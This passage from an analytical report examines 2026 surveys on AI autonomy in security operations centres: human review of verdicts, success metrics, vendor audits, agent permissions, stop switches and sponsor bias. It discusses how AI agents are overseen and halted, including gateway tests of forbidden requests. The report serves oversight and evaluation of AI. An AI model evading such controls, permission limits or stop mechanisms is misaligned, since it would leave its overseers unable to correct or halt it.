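| Darktrace | 85% | 14% |
| Kohgadai | 57% | 43% |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 47% | 53% |

Kohgadai's 43% consists of 30% who let AI take low-risk actions automatically and 13% who also allow medium-risk ones. Strike48's 53% combines 30% who reported high or full autonomy with 23% who let agents act within defined boundaries. Darktrace's respondents had to choose one level for the whole SOC, so someone whose AI blocks suspicious addresses on its own but asks a person before isolating a laptop could reasonably have chosen the middle level, which requires human approval. Darktrace also does not give the number of respondents with these results.

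The surveys also disagree about complete autonomy. In the SANS AI survey, 7% of AI users described their deployment as "fully autonomous", while Kohgadai reports that no respondent allowed full unsupervised autonomy. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if 7% of all AI users allowed such autonomy, a random sample of 100 users, about the number in Prophet's survey, would have less than a 0.1% chance of including none of them.

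The difference probably comes from the wording. SANS defined "fully autonomous" as operating with very little oversight, rather than none. It also offered the term as one answer to a question about maturity, alongside "experimental" and "mission-critical", so a team with a small autonomous pilot fits two answers but could choose only one. The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many SOCs let AI contain attacks without supervision.

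When SANS gave practitioners a list of tasks and asked how confident they were in AI decisions without human interaction, 37% ticked alert triage and 30% ticked confirming a real threat. The ticks don't show how confident the practitioners were, or whether their SOCs let AI do those tasks alone.

**Human review remains common.** According to Kohgadai, 57% of AI users require a person to review every verdict before the AI closes an alert. This is practical for the median organisation in the survey, which receives about 100 alerts a day and would need just under seven hours to review them at four minutes each. An organisation with 1,000 alerts a day would need about 67 hours, so it would have to employ many analysts or rush the reviews. The survey didn't test whether reviewers notice mistakes, and Bono's phishing trial suggests that they often accept wrong verdicts.

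Strike48 also asked what leaders would need before trusting agents with more autonomy. Proven accuracy in their own environment came first, at 57%, followed by a full audit trail at 53%. Limits enforced technically rather than through instructions got 46%, and a reliable way to undo actions got 40%. These figures don't measure how many SOCs already meet these conditions.

### More teams measure time saved than missed attacks

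SANS asked organisations how they measure the success of their AI. The most common answer was time and cost savings, and only a quarter tracked recall.

| Measure | Share tracking it |
|---|---:|
| Time and cost savings | 45% |
| Reduction in false-positive alerts | 41% |
| Time from detection to response | 38% |
| Precision | 37% |
| Recall | 25% |
| False-positive rate | 17% |

An AI that closed every alert would do very well on the first two measures, and only recall would directly expose the failure.

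The 25% may overstate how many teams know their AI's recall. A team that calculates recall only from the attacks it discovered will get too high a figure, and the survey didn't cover how teams calculated theirs.

The validation methods have similar gaps. In the SANS survey, 52% carried out periodic reviews, 49% reviewed incidents afterwards, 41% ran the AI in parallel with older systems and 29% compared it with industry benchmarks. Incident reviews and parallel runs can't reveal an attack that nothing detected, and none of the four answers explicitly includes planting known attacks. In Prophet's survey, 32% of AI users did something closer to this by testing verdicts against labelled data or red-team exercises, while 19% relied on accuracy figures from the vendor. Respondents could use several methods, so some of that 19% may also have done their own tests.

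The share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Active use of AI in security also rose over that period, from 50% to 78%, so more people were in a position to see it fail. The increase in reports therefore doesn't show that the AI got worse. Some 22% said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction more than ten times in a year, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how often those teams used the tool.

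Darktrace reports that 96% of its respondents said defensive AI significantly improved their security capabilities. That is compatible with the 63% reporting shortcomings, because a tool can save hours every day and still miss attacks. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* subtracts the 63% from 100% and wrongly concludes that only 37% trust AI. SANS did not ask whether respondents trusted AI, and people may trust a tool for writing reports despite its failures or distrust it without having seen any.

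### Vendors, audits and permissions

Organisations assess vendors' AI more often than they did a year ago, but also trust vendors more. In the SANS survey, 69% of respondents carried out AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers, up from 57%. Bromiley reports that 47% of the same respondents trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27%. He infers that the assessments must be form-filling. They may be, but an organisation could also test a product thoroughly before buying it and never audit the vendor again, so a model change six months later could go unnoticed.

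Another 54% said that there were no established frameworks for AI audits, almost the same as the 52% in 2025. NIST's draft profile could eventually help, but for now auditors largely decide for themselves what counts as an adequate check. One auditor might read a containment agent's policy, while another sends forbidden requests to the gateway to see whether it blocks them. Both could report that they had audited the agent, though only the second would have tested whether its limits work.

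Organisations can be less confident about their oversight of AI when asked about details. In a survey reported by Help Net Security, 84% claimed visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This comparison is more convincing than most because the same respondents answered both questions. The survey covered AI agents of all kinds, so the figures for SOCs may differ.

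The same respondents seemed to prefer the AI's built-in constraints to an explicit list of permissions. When asked for their two main controls, only about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio told Help Net Security that companies find it hard to specify what a new agent needs and don't want to disrupt useful work. He said they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. An expiry date on the original permission would force them to decide whether to restrict it.

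Stopping an AI is another weak point. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56% of more than 3,400 respondents in auditing, security and related work did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if AI caused serious harm. Many of these people don't work in SOCs, and an auditor may not know about a stop switch that the engineers test every month. But a SOC analyst on night duty should know how quickly the AI can be stopped.

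### Who answers and who sells the remedy

All these surveys depend on people choosing to answer, and people who have written AI rules may be more willing to answer questions about them. The SANS AI survey also included only people whose organisations were using AI or planning to, so its 78% adoption rate can't apply to organisations in general.

A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. Suppose 30% of SOCs have clear AI rules, and staff at those SOCs are twice as likely to answer a survey. About 46% of respondents will report having rules, whether 100 people answer or 10,000. Nobody knows how large this bias is in the published surveys, or even which way it runs, since people frustrated by a lack of rules may also be keen to respond.

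The sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. A vendor can use high adoption to suggest to buyers that they are falling behind, and poor governance to suggest that they need a product with better controls. Swimlane's *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) says the findings point to the gaps "that AI-powered automation is built to close". Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations 2026* (2026) calls the company's own survey "vendor-neutral".

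Companies can also change findings when they promote them. Cyber Daily's *AI wins over security teams, but governance concerns rise among executives* (2026) reports a survey of 500 security professionals that the vendor Rapid7 commissioned. Security leaders were 1.6 times as likely as operational managers to be strongly concerned about how AI vendors handle their data. On its own website, Rapid7 (2026) broadens this to concern about "AI governance" and compares leaders with "practitioners" instead of operational managers.

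A contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) promotes the vendor Conifers and discusses a survey of about 200 SOCs by SOC-CMM, which publishes a maturity model for SOCs. Only about 10% reported excellent value from AI, and 39% named governance as the hardest area to improve. The article attributes the successful SOCs' results to connected AI across every stage of the work, which is what Conifers sells, but the figures it gives don't establish that link. It also reports that the distribution of value was nearly identical across in-house, hybrid and outsourced SOCs, but that comparison doesn't measure how their AI was connected.

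Prophet would probably benefit if more SOCs trusted AI to act alone, so its survey's finding that most users still have a person review every verdict is somewhat more credible. Prophet also reports that 46% of teams that tried to build their own AI tools had abandoned them, replaced them or never got them into production. That figure deserves more caution, because Prophet sells an alternative to building them.

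### Whether rules reduce harm

None of the surveys measured whether guardrails prevent wrongful containment or missed attacks. They covered whether organisations had policies, programmes and review steps, but did not include checks of the software, so a SOC that had never tested its stop switch could give the same answers as one that had. The published results also don't show how many SOCs have rate caps, lists of alerts the AI may never close, or permissions that expire.

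Adding a survey question about harm would not be enough. Suppose one SOC keeps good records and finds 20 wrongful isolations in a year, while staff at another SOC, which keeps no records, remember two. The survey could make the SOC with good records look ten times as dangerous. Large organisations are also more likely to have both formal rules and many incidents, so a simple comparison might suggest that the rules cause the incidents.

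A stronger study would count verified mistakes the same way everywhere and introduce a limit in some places before others. For example, a company could require a second sign of an attack before isolation in a randomly chosen half of its offices. It could then compare the number of wrongful isolations and the spread of planted attacks between the two halves. Mistakes that affect thousands of laptops at once would be too rare for such a trial, so SOCs would still have to test the rate cap by simulating such mistakes.
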